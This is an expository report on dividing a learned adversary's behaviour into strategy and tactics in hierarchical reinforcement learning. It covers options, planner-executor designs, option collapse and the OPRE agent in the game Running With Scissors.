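# Splitting an adversary's behaviour into strategy and tactics in reinforcement learning

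## Learned adversaries, strategy and tactics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon, Go and StarCraft, and simulated attackers that move through a model of a company's network to help its defenders find weak points.

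A learned adversary is an agent whose reward rises when another agent's reward falls, or that developers train to defeat a defender. Developers decide what earns reward, but they don't write the adversary's plan. Its behaviour comes from training, so anyone who wants to know what it is doing has to work backwards from its actions or from the numbers inside it. One way to do this is to describe the behaviour at two levels, as people do with human opponents. The slower level, usually called strategy, includes going for the left flank or gathering information before committing. The faster level, usually called tactics, consists of the individual steps the adversary takes.

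### The parts of a reinforcement learner

The agent makes decisions, and its environment is everything else, including opponents. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a reward. It picks actions using a policy, written π, which gives either a single action or a probability for each available action.

An agent that grabbed the largest reward at every step would play most games badly. *Reward*, in the terms of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), measures performance at the moment, while *value* measures it over the long run, and most learning algorithms centre on estimating value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step t as

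G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from there on.

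Most agents cannot see everything that matters, a condition known as partial observability. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. When it sees a door, it could be in any of many places, each of which calls for a different action. The agent therefore has to remember some of what it has seen. Against an adversary, more is hidden, because the agent also cannot see what the opponent has seen, what it holds or what it is about to do.

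Many algorithms learn a value for each action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, corrects these estimates after every step by means of the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in it. The TD error is the gap between the value the agent had predicted and the value implied by the reward and the next situation. Suppose the agent valued an action at 10, received a reward of 1, and reached a situation where its best action has a value of 20. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 9. The algorithm then adds a fraction of this error to the old estimate, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from 10 to 10.9. A large TD error means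 the agent's prediction was far off, so it can help identify the moments when training changed direction.

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action in a given situation and highest when every action is equally likely. Entropy tends to fall as an agent comes to favour certain actions, whether or not those actions are good.

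### What a reward curve leaves out

In a small problem, the Q-values fit into a table that a reader could go through row by row. Large problems need a neural network instead, which can't be read this way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers that try to make up for this loss of readability.

Developers usually look at a curve of reward over training. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, point out that for a simulated network attacker, reward curves and final success rates do not show when the agent changed its approach or why. A rising curve can also come from an agent that repeats a low-value action, earning a small reward each time without advancing the attack.

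Two agents can also earn the same reward by behaving differently. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents together in a simple world with three hills, all equally far from the starting point, where each agent was rewarded for reaching any hill. They repeated the training 50 times and compared two runs with similar final returns. One agent behaved similarly in both runs, but the other two had settled on different hills. This result is almost built into the task, because every hill gives the same reward. But many contests have several routes to the same score, and a defender who has prepared for one may be helpless against another.

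Competition adds a further difficulty, because reward then measures an agent only relative to its opponent. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The game was zero-sum, so a flat reward curve could mean that both teams were improving at the same pace or that both had stalled. Rating systems like Elo, used in chess, can track improvement by comparing each version of an agent with earlier versions. But as Baker and colleagues note, a higher rating does not show whether the agent found a new strategy or got better at an old one.

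Late in training, Baker and colleagues' seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to defend against this by locking every box in place before the seekers could move, but the hiders' reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues think that small teams often lacked the time to lock all the boxes. A developer looking only at the reward curve would have missed the new defence. Baker and colleagues found it by watching play, measuring how far boxes moved and counting how many the agents locked. They concede that such measurements are also incomplete, since the distance an agent covers doesn't show its direction.

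A two-layer description is one answer to all this, but layered agents were mostly built for other purposes. Saulières observes that researchers developed hierarchical policies to improve performance and generalisation, though 12 of the 20 works on such policies in the survey deal with making the policy interpretable. When a layered agent is readable, that is often a by-product and needs to be checked.

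### What counts as strategy and what as tactics

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, borrow a four-part scheme from strategic planning. Goals are high-level statements of what a side wants to accomplish, and objectives are quantities that determine whether it has done so. Strategies are plans for meeting the objectives, and tactics are the low-level actions that carry out a strategy. In a combat game, the goal is to win the engagement, an objective might be to keep casualties low, a strategy might be to fight defensively, and the tactics are each side's particular movements. Both sides know the goal and can observe the tactics. The opponent's objectives and strategy are hidden, but they should be reflected in its tactics, so it is reasonable to try to infer them.

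Rucker and colleagues then match the scheme to the parts of a reinforcement learner. The goal is to maximise expected reward, and tactics are the pairs of situation and action that a policy produces. Objectives and strategy both go into the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation. Putting strategy there makes sense because a reward function does not depend on how the environment works, whereas a policy does. An aggressive side that fights on different ground will move differently but remain just as aggressive. But combining objectives and strategy reduces the four levels to three, so an analyst given only the reward function could not distinguish a side that wants few casualties from one that fights defensively for some other reason.

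For most purposes two levels are enough. A strategy is a slowly changing choice of what to pursue. Tactics are the choices of each primitive action (the smallest move that the environment allows), given the situation and the strategy. The strategic layer is the part of an agent, or of a model of the agent, that represents the strategy, and the tactical layer is the part that picks the primitive actions. An agent with a flat policy maps observations directly to actions and has no explicit strategic layer. An analyst can still build a model of such an agent that includes a strategic layer, so the presence of one in a model does not prove that the agent has one.

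In game theory, "strategy" has a different meaning: a complete policy specifying what the player would do in every possible situation. The two senses are the same in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because the player makes one move and the game is over. But if playing rock takes a few hundred steps, two agents that both go for rock by different routes are following different strategies in the game theorist's sense and the same strategy in the sense used here. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *OPtions as REsponses*, deal with this by calling the long sequence of actions an implementation of the strategy.

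The word "tactic" causes confusion in computer security. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's reason for using a technique. The current list for company networks has 15 tactics, including reconnaissance, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and exfiltration (stealing data). These are aims, so they belong to the strategic layer in the two-level vocabulary.

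Recent work on simulated attackers and defenders uses "strategy" and "tactics" in several senses. In *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), the attackers' upper policy issues a "strategic subgoal" made up of a tactic, a target zone and a level of risk, so the tactic is part of the strategy. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), the upper policy does "strategic targeting" by selecting a part of the network, and the lower policy does "tactical execution" by choosing a defensive action there. This is close to the sense used in this report. Goel and colleagues use the terms for levels of analysis. Their strategic level covers how an agent explores and how its behaviour shifts as an attack progresses, and their tactical level covers how its preferences among actions develop. The main agent in their experiments, a deep Q-learning agent, has a flat policy.

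### Running With Scissors

Running With Scissors, a game devised by Vezhnevets and colleagues, separates strategy from tactics unusually cleanly. It is rock-paper-scissors spread out over space. Two players start at random positions on a grid of 13 by 21 squares, and each sees only a 4-by-4 patch around itself. The grid has 36 evenly spaced tiles, each holding rock, paper or scissors. The resource is fixed on 18 of the tiles and random on the rest. Each player starts with one of each resource in its inventory and collects more by stepping on tiles. A player can tag the other with a special action that reaches a 3-by-3 area in front of it, and it makes no difference who tags whom. The game ends after a tag or after 500 steps.

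Only then do the players score, according to what they hold. Write a player's inventory as v = (rock, paper, scissors) and the opponent's as w. The player's reward is

r = (v / ‖v‖) M (w / ‖w‖)ᵀ

and the opponent receives −r. M is 100 times the payoff table of rock-paper-scissors, with rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). The double bars stand for the size of an inventory, taken in the figures below as its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Dividing by length means that proportions count and totals do not: (2, 10, 2) would score exactly as (1, 5, 1) does. Because everyone starts with one of each resource, a player that wants a pure inventory has to collect a good deal of one kind and keep off the others.

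Suppose the opponent has chosen rock and holds (5, 1, 1), which has a length of √27, or about 5.2. Multiplying M by this inventory gives 0 for rock, 400 for paper and −400 for scissors, before dividing by the lengths. A player that chose paper and collected plenty of it, and holds (1, 5, 1), earns (5 × 400 − 1 × 400) / (√27 × √27) = 1600 / 27, or about 59. One that chose paper but found little of it, and holds (1, 2, 1), earns 400 / (√6 × √27), or about 31. The table shows some other possible outcomes.

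| What the player did | Inventory (rock, paper, scissors) | Reward against (5, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected paper well | (1, 5, 1) | 59 |
| Collected little paper | (1, 2, 1) | 31 |
| Collected paper but also picked up scissors | (1, 5, 4) | 12 |
| Collected nothing | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Collected rock, like the opponent | (5, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Collected few scissors | (1, 1, 2) | −31 |
| Collected scissors well | (1, 1, 5) | −59 |

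A low score can thus come from a wrong choice or from poor execution of the right one. Of the two players that scored zero, one did nothing and the other competently gathered the wrong thing. The bottom two rows show that once a player has settled on scissors, the better it collects them, the more it loses. A developer who judged execution by the score would therefore rate the clumsy collector above the skilled one. A learning algorithm that relies only on the final reward has the same problem, and Vezhnevets and colleagues built their layered agent, OPRE, largely to solve it.

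To choose well, a player needs to find out what the opponent is collecting, and can scout the grid to see which squares are empty. An empty square that always starts with rock is good evidence that the opponent took a rock, while an empty square whose starting contents are random is much weaker evidence. The player therefore chooses a strategy from partial information and may have to change it partway through.

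The game also complicates the idea that a strategy is a reward function. Both players face the same scoring rule whatever they collect, so a reward function that an analyst recovers for a paper collector can only mean that the agent behaves as if paper were worth points. Vezhnevets and colleagues did make the strategy part of the reward for some of the opponents they trained, which received 10 extra points for each resource of one assigned kind and lost 5 for each of any other.

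An analyst might explain the result of the player that scored 12 by saying that the agent chose paper (the strategic layer) and then gathered it carelessly (the tactical layer). One question is whether the agent or the model provides anything a person can read as "paper", or only a string of numbers that the analyst has labelled. A readable account may still be false, so it also matters whether the supposed choice drives the actions. This depends on whether the agent would have walked to different tiles if the strategic layer had held "scissors". The account must also remain accurate when the adversary changes. The agent may switch to another strategy it already has because the opponent has turned from rock to scissors, or further training may give it a way of playing that isn't on the analyst's list of strategies.

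## What a two-level policy is

A two-level policy has a strategic layer above a tactical one. Researchers formalize this division in three main ways, which differ in what the upper layer passes to the lower one and how long it stays in effect.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, widened the usual notion of an action to include options, which are policies that run for a stretch of time. An option o consists of:

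- a start condition I, the set of situations in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy π(a | s, o), the probability of each primitive action a in situation s while the option runs
- a stopping rule β(s, o), the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches situation s.

An upper policy μ(o | s) picks among the options. In the usual arrangement, called call-and-return, the agent follows the chosen option's policy until that option's stopping rule ends it, and then the upper policy picks again.

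In Running With Scissors, "collect paper" could be an option. It might start anywhere, steer the player to the nearest paper tile while avoiding other tiles, and stop once the player holds five paper or sees the opponent. Because the stopping rule depends on the situation, the option might last 8 steps in one game and 80 in another. Many designers use simpler stopping rules. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of layered reinforcement learning, describes two common ones, which are to end every option after a fixed number of steps or to give it a constant chance of stopping at each step. With a chance of 1 in 10, an option lasts ten steps on average.

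A primitive action is itself an option. It can start wherever the action is available, always takes that action, and stops after one step.

### Planner and executor

A planner issues a subgoal rather than choosing from a list of routines, and the executor receives that subgoal together with its observation. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) uses a strict version of this form. Every k steps, the planner observes the situation s and issues a subgoal g. The executor then picks actions from a policy π(a | s, g) and receives reward for meeting the subgoal, while the planner receives the task's own reward.

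The form goes back to 1993, when Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a hierarchy of "managers" to find a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with managers for the areas at each scale. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current area. Under a rule that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, a manager rewards its subordinate for obeying, whether or not the order was good. Under information hiding, each manager observes the state only at the scale of its own choices, and a subordinate has no access to the orders its manager received.

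Reward hiding would remove the executor's incentive to gather scissors badly against an opponent that collects rocks. Because the executor would earn reward for following the order "scissors", it would learn to gather them well, and the loss would count against the planner that gave the order.

The best-known modern version comes from Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner turns each observation into a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and its subgoal is a direction in which those numbers should move. If s_t is the summary at step t and g_t the subgoal, the executor's bonus is

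r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

where c is 10 in their main experiments. The cosine is 1 when the situation has moved exactly as the planner asked and −1 when it has moved the opposite way. Vezhnevets and colleagues did not hide the task's reward from the executor, which learned from a weighted sum of that reward and the bonus. An executor that learned from the bonus alone scored worse. The compromise helps performance but blurs the division of labour, since an executor with its own stake in the outcome has a reason to depart from a bad subgoal.

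Both of these systems depart from a strict schedule of one subgoal every k steps. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, control returns to a manager when the agent crosses into a new area at that manager's scale, so the number of steps a subgoal lasts varies. In FeUdal Networks, the planner produces a new direction at every step and the executor acts on the sum of the last ten, so the instruction changes gradually.

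### A mixture over a latent strategy

The mixture form starts from probabilities. It assumes an unobserved variable z, the latent strategy variable, which stands for the current strategy. If h is the history of what the agent has seen and done, the probability of action a is

π(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) π(a | h, z)

Suppose that a player in Running With Scissors has a 0.7 chance of pursuing paper, 0.2 of pursuing scissors and 0.1 of pursuing rock. A paper tile lies to its left. It would step left with probability 0.8 if it wanted paper, 0.1 if it wanted scissors and 0.3 if it wanted rock. The overall chance of a step to the left is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.61. If an observer sees the player step left, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is after paper from 0.7 to (0.7 × 0.8) / 0.61, or about 0.92. Dayan and Hinton use the same kind of weighted sum to calculate how likely their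 agent is to move south, taking it over all the commands that the level above might give.

Nothing in the formula makes z last. A model could draw a new value at every step and still fit the definition. Options add the missing rule. If option z is running when the agent reaches situation s′, the probability that option z′ runs next is

p(z′ | z, s′) = (1 − β(s′, z)) · 1[z′ = z] + β(s′, z) μ(z′ | s′)

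where 1[z′ = z] equals 1 if the option is unchanged and 0 otherwise. With a stopping chance of 0.1 and three equally likely options, the same option continues with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93. An option agent whose current option is hidden from the observer is therefore a mixture in which z tends to persist. OPRE, the agent built for Running With Scissors, also has a policy of the mixture form.

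| Form | What the upper level supplies | When it can change | What the lower level usually learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A routine from a list | When the stopping rule ends the routine | The task's reward, or a reward for that option |
| Planner and executor | A subgoal | Every k steps, in the strict version | Meeting the subgoal |
| Mixture | A value of z | At any step, unless the model forbids it | Whatever the model's designer chose |

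### What the layers offer an analyst

The most obvious benefit is a shorter record. In a 500-step game of Running With Scissors, a planner that issues a subgoal every ten steps makes 50 high-level choices, and one that uses longer options may make only a handful. The record is shorter only if each choice lasts for several steps. The planner in FeUdal Networks would produce 500 directions in the same game, and a bare mixture would produce 500 sets of probabilities. A short record also doesn't show how well the player carried out each choice. A player that collects paper well and one that carelessly picks up scissors on the way could have identical upper-level records and very different scores.

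The layers may also give the choice a name, such as "collect paper". A defender learns more from that name than from a list of moves, and can use it to predict where the player will go next. Finally, because the choice is separate, an analyst can hold a subgoal fixed and watch what the executor does. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this in the submarine game Seaquest, where one of the fixed subgoals sent the submarine up for air.

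How useful a subgoal's name is depends on where it came from. Subgoals that a designer writes by hand are readable from the start, like the compass directions that Dayan and Hinton used as orders. Saulières describes several systems that label one of the levels with symbols or ordinary language, and three in which a planning program produces a sequence of named steps and the agent learns a separate low-level policy for each step.

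Even so, a hand-written name only records what the designer intended. Dayan and Hinton point out that an order need not mean anything to the executor when training begins. Its meaning is whatever effect it comes to have on the executor's choices. If the executor learned badly, the order "north" may reliably send the agent into a wall. Kreidieh and colleagues describe a related problem. Early in training, the planner cannot distinguish a subgoal that was a poor choice from one that the executor couldn't reach. An analyst reading the record of a half-trained agent faces the same ambiguity.

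Someone has to interpret a learned subgoal before it can be named. In FeUdal Networks, each subgoal is a direction in a learned space, represented as a list of numbers. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried to interpret these directions in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player earns no reward until it reaches a key. For each moment of play, they searched for the later moment at which the change in the game's situation best matched the direction set by the planner. Many of the directions led to the same few moments, two of which roughly corresponded to the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had picked by hand as subgoals. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one room of one game, and a person still had to look at the frames to identify what they showed.

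Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the two levels separately to keep the subgoals meaningful. They thought that if they had trained the whole network on the task's reward, with the planner learning from whatever helped the executor, the subgoals would have become ordinary internal variables.

### Why behaviour does not fix the layers

There is a short argument that analysts can't work out an agent's layers from its behaviour alone unless they make further assumptions.

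1. Any flat policy can be rewritten as a two-level policy with a single option. The option can start anywhere, follows the flat policy and never stops.
2. Any flat policy can also be rewritten with one option for each primitive action. Each option lasts a single step, and the upper policy picks it exactly as often as the flat policy picks the action.
3. Both rewritten policies give every action the same probability as the original in every situation, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.
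4. In the single-option version the upper level decides nothing, and in the other version it decides everything.

Behaviour alone therefore does not determine what belongs to the strategic layer. The player who steps left with probability 0.61 could be following one option that steps left 61% of the time, an upper policy that picks an option called "left" 61% of the time, or the mixture of paper, scissors and rock.

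Imitation learning has a similar problem. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Observation* that many different reward functions can explain the same optimal policy, and several policies can explain the same set of demonstrations. One well-known method picks the most random policy that is consistent with the demonstrations, a criterion that comes from outside the data. An analyst who wants to identify a policy's layers likewise has to add a requirement that the behaviour does not supply.

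Inspecting an agent's network is of limited use for telling whether its policy has two levels. Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy lies in the algorithm, in how behaviour is defined and learned, and not in the architecture. An undivided network may carry options implicitly in its weights, and a network designed with two levels may have an upper level that does not affect behaviour.

### Three ways to narrow the choice

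One reply is to require that a strategy persist. This rules out having one option per action, since those options change at every step, but it still allows a single option that lasts for ever. A persistent label also might not describe a strategy. In Running With Scissors, an analyst could divide play into "left half of the grid" and "right half of the grid". A player might stay in each half for dozens of steps, but the labels would not distinguish a rock collector from a paper collector. Requiring persistence can also delay the recognition of a real change in strategy. A rock collector that finds most of the paper tiles already empty should switch strategy at once, and a model that requires long strategies will recognise the switch late.

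Another reply is to require that the layers make the agent simpler to describe. A single option saves nothing, because it contains the whole policy. One option per action saves nothing either, because the record of upper-level choices is as long as the list of actions. But suppose a player picks one of three resources at random before each game, then passes 20 forks, each with one path to each resource, and always takes the path to the chosen one. A description that ignores the past needs about 1.6 bits for each fork, or 32 in all. Naming the resource once takes about 1.6 bits and determines the path at every fork.

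A flat policy with a memory can do nearly as well as the layered description, because after the first fork its history includes which resource the player took, and that is enough to predict the rest. Any mixture over z defines a flat policy over histories that gives the actions exactly the same probabilities, so the record of actions alone can never favour the layered description. The saving has to come from a shorter statement of the policy. "Walk to the nearest tile of kind z" is one rule with three settings, whereas a flat rule has to infer the player's aim from the history each time. How much shorter the layered version is depends on the language in which the analyst writes the rules, and two analysts could reasonably disagree.

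The strictest requirement is that the upper-level choice has a causal effect on behaviour. If an analyst changes that choice from "paper" to "scissors" and keeps everything else the same, the player should set off for different tiles. A policy with a single option fails this test because there is no other option to switch to. A policy with one option per action passes, but each choice affects only one step, so the choice must also be required to persist. The analyst also needs access to the agent's internals. A flat agent has no upper-level choice to change, and changing z in an analyst's model of that agent shows only how the model works.

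For a player that chooses among three resources, the division into rock, paper and scissors does well on all these tests. Each choice can last for a couple of hundred steps and allows a single simple rule, and changing it should redirect the player. Sometimes, though, a single option is correct. A player that has only ever learned to gather paper has one strategy, so if a model finds three, two of them are spurious.

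### Option collapse

The ambiguity is a problem for training as well as for outside observers, because the reward depends on what the agent does and not on how it divides the work. Vezhnevets and colleagues observe that options learned purely from the task's reward tend to degenerate in one of two ways: either one option solves the whole task, or the upper policy changes option at every step. These are the two rewritten policies in the argument above, and in both the layers carry no information. This failure is called option collapse.

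The clearest account of how options shrink comes from Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. The option-critic learns the options' policies, their stopping rules and their values together from the task's reward, and the designer specifies only how many options there should be. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o in situation s, and let V(s) be the value of choosing afresh. Bacon and colleagues prove that, to increase the return, training should adjust the stopping probability β(s, o) in proportion to

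−(Q(s, o) − V(s))

The current option should last longer if it is worth more than choosing again, and stop sooner if it is worth less. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) gives the same interpretation of the result.

The rule is sensible at each step, but it makes options shorter over time. If the upper policy always picks the most valuable option, then V(s) is the value of the best option available, and Q(s, o) − V(s) can never be above zero. Training can therefore raise the stopping probability but not lower it. Suppose that "collect rock" is worth 10.000 and "collect paper" 10.005. The gap hardly matters to the player and may only be an error in the estimates, yet training makes the rock option more likely to stop. Bacon and colleagues saw options shorten in their Atari experiments and thought it was expected, because primitive actions are in theory enough to solve any such task.

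The same rule does not explain why a single option sometimes takes over. Plausibly, an option that happens to do well at first gets chosen more, so it gets more practice and improves faster than the others.

To keep options from shrinking, Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to Q(s, o) − V(s). In the example, this turns the rock option's disadvantage of 0.005 into an advantage of 0.005, so training now makes the option last longer. In some experiments they instead penalized the agent for each switch. *When Waiting is not an Option* develops this into a deliberation cost. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains the cost as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one to replace it.

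These remedies favour the current option by a margin that the designer has to choose. If the margin is too small, the options still get shorter. If it is too large, a player will go on collecting rock despite good evidence that the opponent is collecting paper. The right size also depends on the scale of the rewards. A margin of 0.01 would probably make little difference in Running With Scissors, where a single good or bad choice can move the score by dozens of points. Any measurement of how long this agent's strategies last therefore partly reflects the margin the designer chose.

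Bacon and colleagues are more optimistic than Vezhnevets and colleagues about learning options from reward. They say that good results don't require extra pressure towards long options. In a small world of four connected rooms, their options tended to stop near the doorways, though nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the option-critic recovered faster than two flat agents. But all four of their Atari agents used the 0.01 margin, and they judged those agents by score, which can be high even when an agent has collapsed.

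Bacon and colleagues found their options easiest to read in Seaquest, when the agent had only two. One specialised in sequences that included the "up" button and the other in sequences that included "down". This pattern is clear and useful, but closer to tactics than to strategy. Even persistent, readable options can leave out the agent's goal. These two describe the submarine's direction, but it may go up either to breathe or to escape from a shark.

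Later work has mostly added the missing structure through extra objectives or constraints. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods in which designers give each option its own objective, restrict where options can start and stop, or require similar options to have similar labels. Other methods train an agent so that an observer can infer the value of z from its behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues note that this guarantees only that different values correspond to different behaviour. In Running With Scissors, z might end up encoding whether a player circles the grid clockwise or anticlockwise, regardless of what the player collects.

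The survey treats the wider problem as unsolved and says it is still unclear what counts as good structure. Finding the structure can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. According to the survey, the extra data and computation are likely to be worthwhile mainly when an agent can reuse its options across many tasks or draw on existing knowledge. A restricted set of options may also exclude the best behaviour, so optimising for performance on one task can make the layers harder to read.

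*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses the option-critic's rule for lengthening and shortening options in networks that send each input to a few of many specialised parts. Any system that relies on this rule alone tends towards shorter options unless its designers penalise switching.

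## Agents built to choose a strategy and then carry it out

Training on reward alone does not push an agent to keep its layers distinct. OPRE (Options as Responses) therefore trains the upper layer to estimate what the opponent is concealing, a task that training can check separately from the score. The lower layer carries out a response to what the opponent is concealing. After a game, a recording shows what the opponent was collecting, so training can correct a wrong estimate even if the agent won.

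Vezhnevets and colleagues compare this use of hindsight to an athlete studying a replay. OPRE uses the hidden information only in training, and during a game it acts on its own observations.

### How OPRE links the opponent to an option

Write x for everything the player has observed so far, and x′ for what the opponent observes at the current step, which the player cannot see. The latent strategy variable z takes one of 16 values. A network q(z | x′) looks at the concealed information and gives each value a probability. The agent then estimates its return as

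V(x, x′) = Σ_z q(z | x′) c(x, z)

where c(x, z) is the return that a player with history x can expect if the opponent is of kind z.

Suppose three of the values have come to represent opponents that collect rock, paper and scissors. A player holding (1, 5, 1), which is mostly paper, can expect about 59 against an equally committed rock collector, 0 against a paper collector and −59 against a scissors collector. If q gives rock a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the estimate is 0.9 × 59 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.05 × 59, or about 50. A network that treated rock and scissors collectors as one kind would predict 0 for both and be wrong by about 59 each time. Learning to predict returns therefore trains q to separate opponents that affect the score differently, but not to separate those that differ only in, say, the order in which they picked up their rocks.

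The agent reuses z to divide its policy. Each value of z has its own option η(a | x, z), and the mixture

π(a | x, x′) = Σ_z q(z | x′) η(a | x, z)

describes how the agent would play if it could see the opponent's side. An option is thus a response to a kind of opponent. If one value of z goes with rock collectors, its option should learn to gather paper. The same value describes both the opponent and the player's own choice, so an analyst who labels it has to say which is meant.

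Because the player can't compute q during a game, a second network, p(z | x), guesses z from the player's own history. The agent acts on

μ(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) η(a | x, z)

Training pulls p towards q by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_z q(z | x′) log [q(z | x′) / p(z | x)]

If q is 0.9 for rock and 0.05 for each of the others, a player that has seen nothing and assigns each kind a probability of one third has a divergence of 0.70. After scouting, it might assign 0.8 to rock and 0.1 to each of the others, lowering the divergence to 0.04. If it had wrongly settled on paper, with 0.8 for paper and 0.1 for each of the others, the divergence would be 1.80, which is higher than before it scouted.

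OPRE's options are looser than those of Sutton and colleagues. *RPM* (2022), which rebuilt OPRE as a point of comparison, notes that they have no explicit rule for when an option starts or ends. The weights on the options can change at every step. To discourage this, Vezhnevets and colleagues added two entropy terms to the quantity that training minimises:

H_T(q) − H_B(q)

H_T is the entropy of the option weights after they are averaged over time within a game, and H_B is the entropy after they are averaged over a batch of games. An agent that uses one option for everything has zero for both, so H_T − H_B is 0. The difference is also 0 for an agent that switches constantly among three options, because both entropies are about 1.10. If an agent keeps to one option within each game but uses all three equally across games, H_T is 0 and H_B is 1.10, so the difference is −1.10. The terms therefore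 favour this agent over the first two, which show the two forms of option collapse. Some of the resulting persistence comes from the designers, as it does with the option-critic's margin.

### Separating a wrong guess from poor execution

Suppose a player thinks its opponent is collecting scissors, so it gathers rock. The opponent has actually gathered paper, and the player loses. It should have chosen scissors, but nothing was wrong with how it gathered rock, and the same skill will be useful against another opponent. Vezhnevets and colleagues want the agent to change its decision to play rock without making its rock option more like scissors. A flat agent cannot separate the choice of strategy from the skill of carrying it out, and the researchers expect it to cycle from one strategy to another.

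OPRE separates learning the options from learning to choose among them by training the options on π, the policy that uses q, even though the games come from μ, the policy that uses p. A correction called V-trace weights each step according to how likely π is to take the action compared with μ. Suppose the rock option steps onto a nearby rock tile with probability 0.9, and the paper and scissors options each do so with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the agent loses a game in which p puts 0.9 of its weight on the rock option and 0.05 on each of the others, while q puts 0.9 on the scissors option and 0.05 on each of the others. Then μ takes the step with probability 0.815 and π with probability 0.0925. V-trace gives the step a weight of 0.0925 / 0.815, or about 0.11, so the loss hardly changes the options. It still corrects p, because p is far from q and training reduces the divergence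 between them.

Now suppose the player guessed correctly but picked up paper on its way to the scissors. Then p and q nearly agree, the weight is close to 1, and the options receive the full correction.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also block the policy's training signal from reaching q, so q learns only from predicting returns and from the divergence, which pulls q and p towards each other. The kinds of opponent that z represents therefore depend partly on which kinds the player can learn to recognise.

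When the player's observations don't contain enough information for p to match q, as at the start of a game, the options train for a policy that uses information the player doesn't have. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore built a variant, OPRE mix PG, whose options also learn from the policy that actually plays.

### Results against unfamiliar opponents

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested their agents in Running With Scissors and in a larger game, RPS Arena. The arena has five players on a 13-by-42 grid, where resources appear at random and grow back. When one player tags another, both score and their inventories reset. The loser moves to a random place and freezes for 50 steps while the game continues. Having four possible opponents on a larger map makes it much harder to work out which resources each one holds.

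For each game, the researchers trained 14 agents together to serve as opponents. Twelve earned bonuses for playing a pure strategy, which meant gathering only their assigned resource, with four agents assigned to each resource. The other two learned from the game's own reward. The researchers compared OPRE with two flat agents. One was a standard network with memory. The other also used the hidden information to estimate returns during training, to test whether hindsight alone would be enough.

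All the agents learned to win when they trained directly against the pure strategies. OPRE mix PG did best in both games. In Running With Scissors, plain OPRE learned faster than the standard flat agent at first but finished behind it. The flat agent with hindsight did no better than the standard one.

The results were very different against held-out pure-strategy opponents, which the agents had never met in training. For each design, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained six agents by having them play one another, and repeated this five times. Both flat designs scored barely above zero, the score expected by chance. OPRE scored highest, and OPRE mix PG, which had been the best at exploiting familiar opponents, scored about half as much.

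Even OPRE earned much less than agents that had trained against the pure strategies. It usually chose the right strategy but carried it out cautiously, winning most of the games that those agents would have won, by smaller margins. An agent trained only against rock collectors has no reason to gather anything but paper. OPRE had learned by playing copies of its own design, which exploit a one-sided inventory, so it kept a more balanced one with a little extra paper. That still beats a rock collector, but by less than an inventory of paper alone.

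The agents never trained against the held-out opponents in this test, but Vezhnevets and colleagues had tuned the designs' settings in Running With Scissors by training and testing against those same opponents. They tuned the flat agent first, then OPRE's additional settings. The tuning makes the exact size of OPRE's lead less reliable, but it doesn't explain a gap between success and near-total failure.

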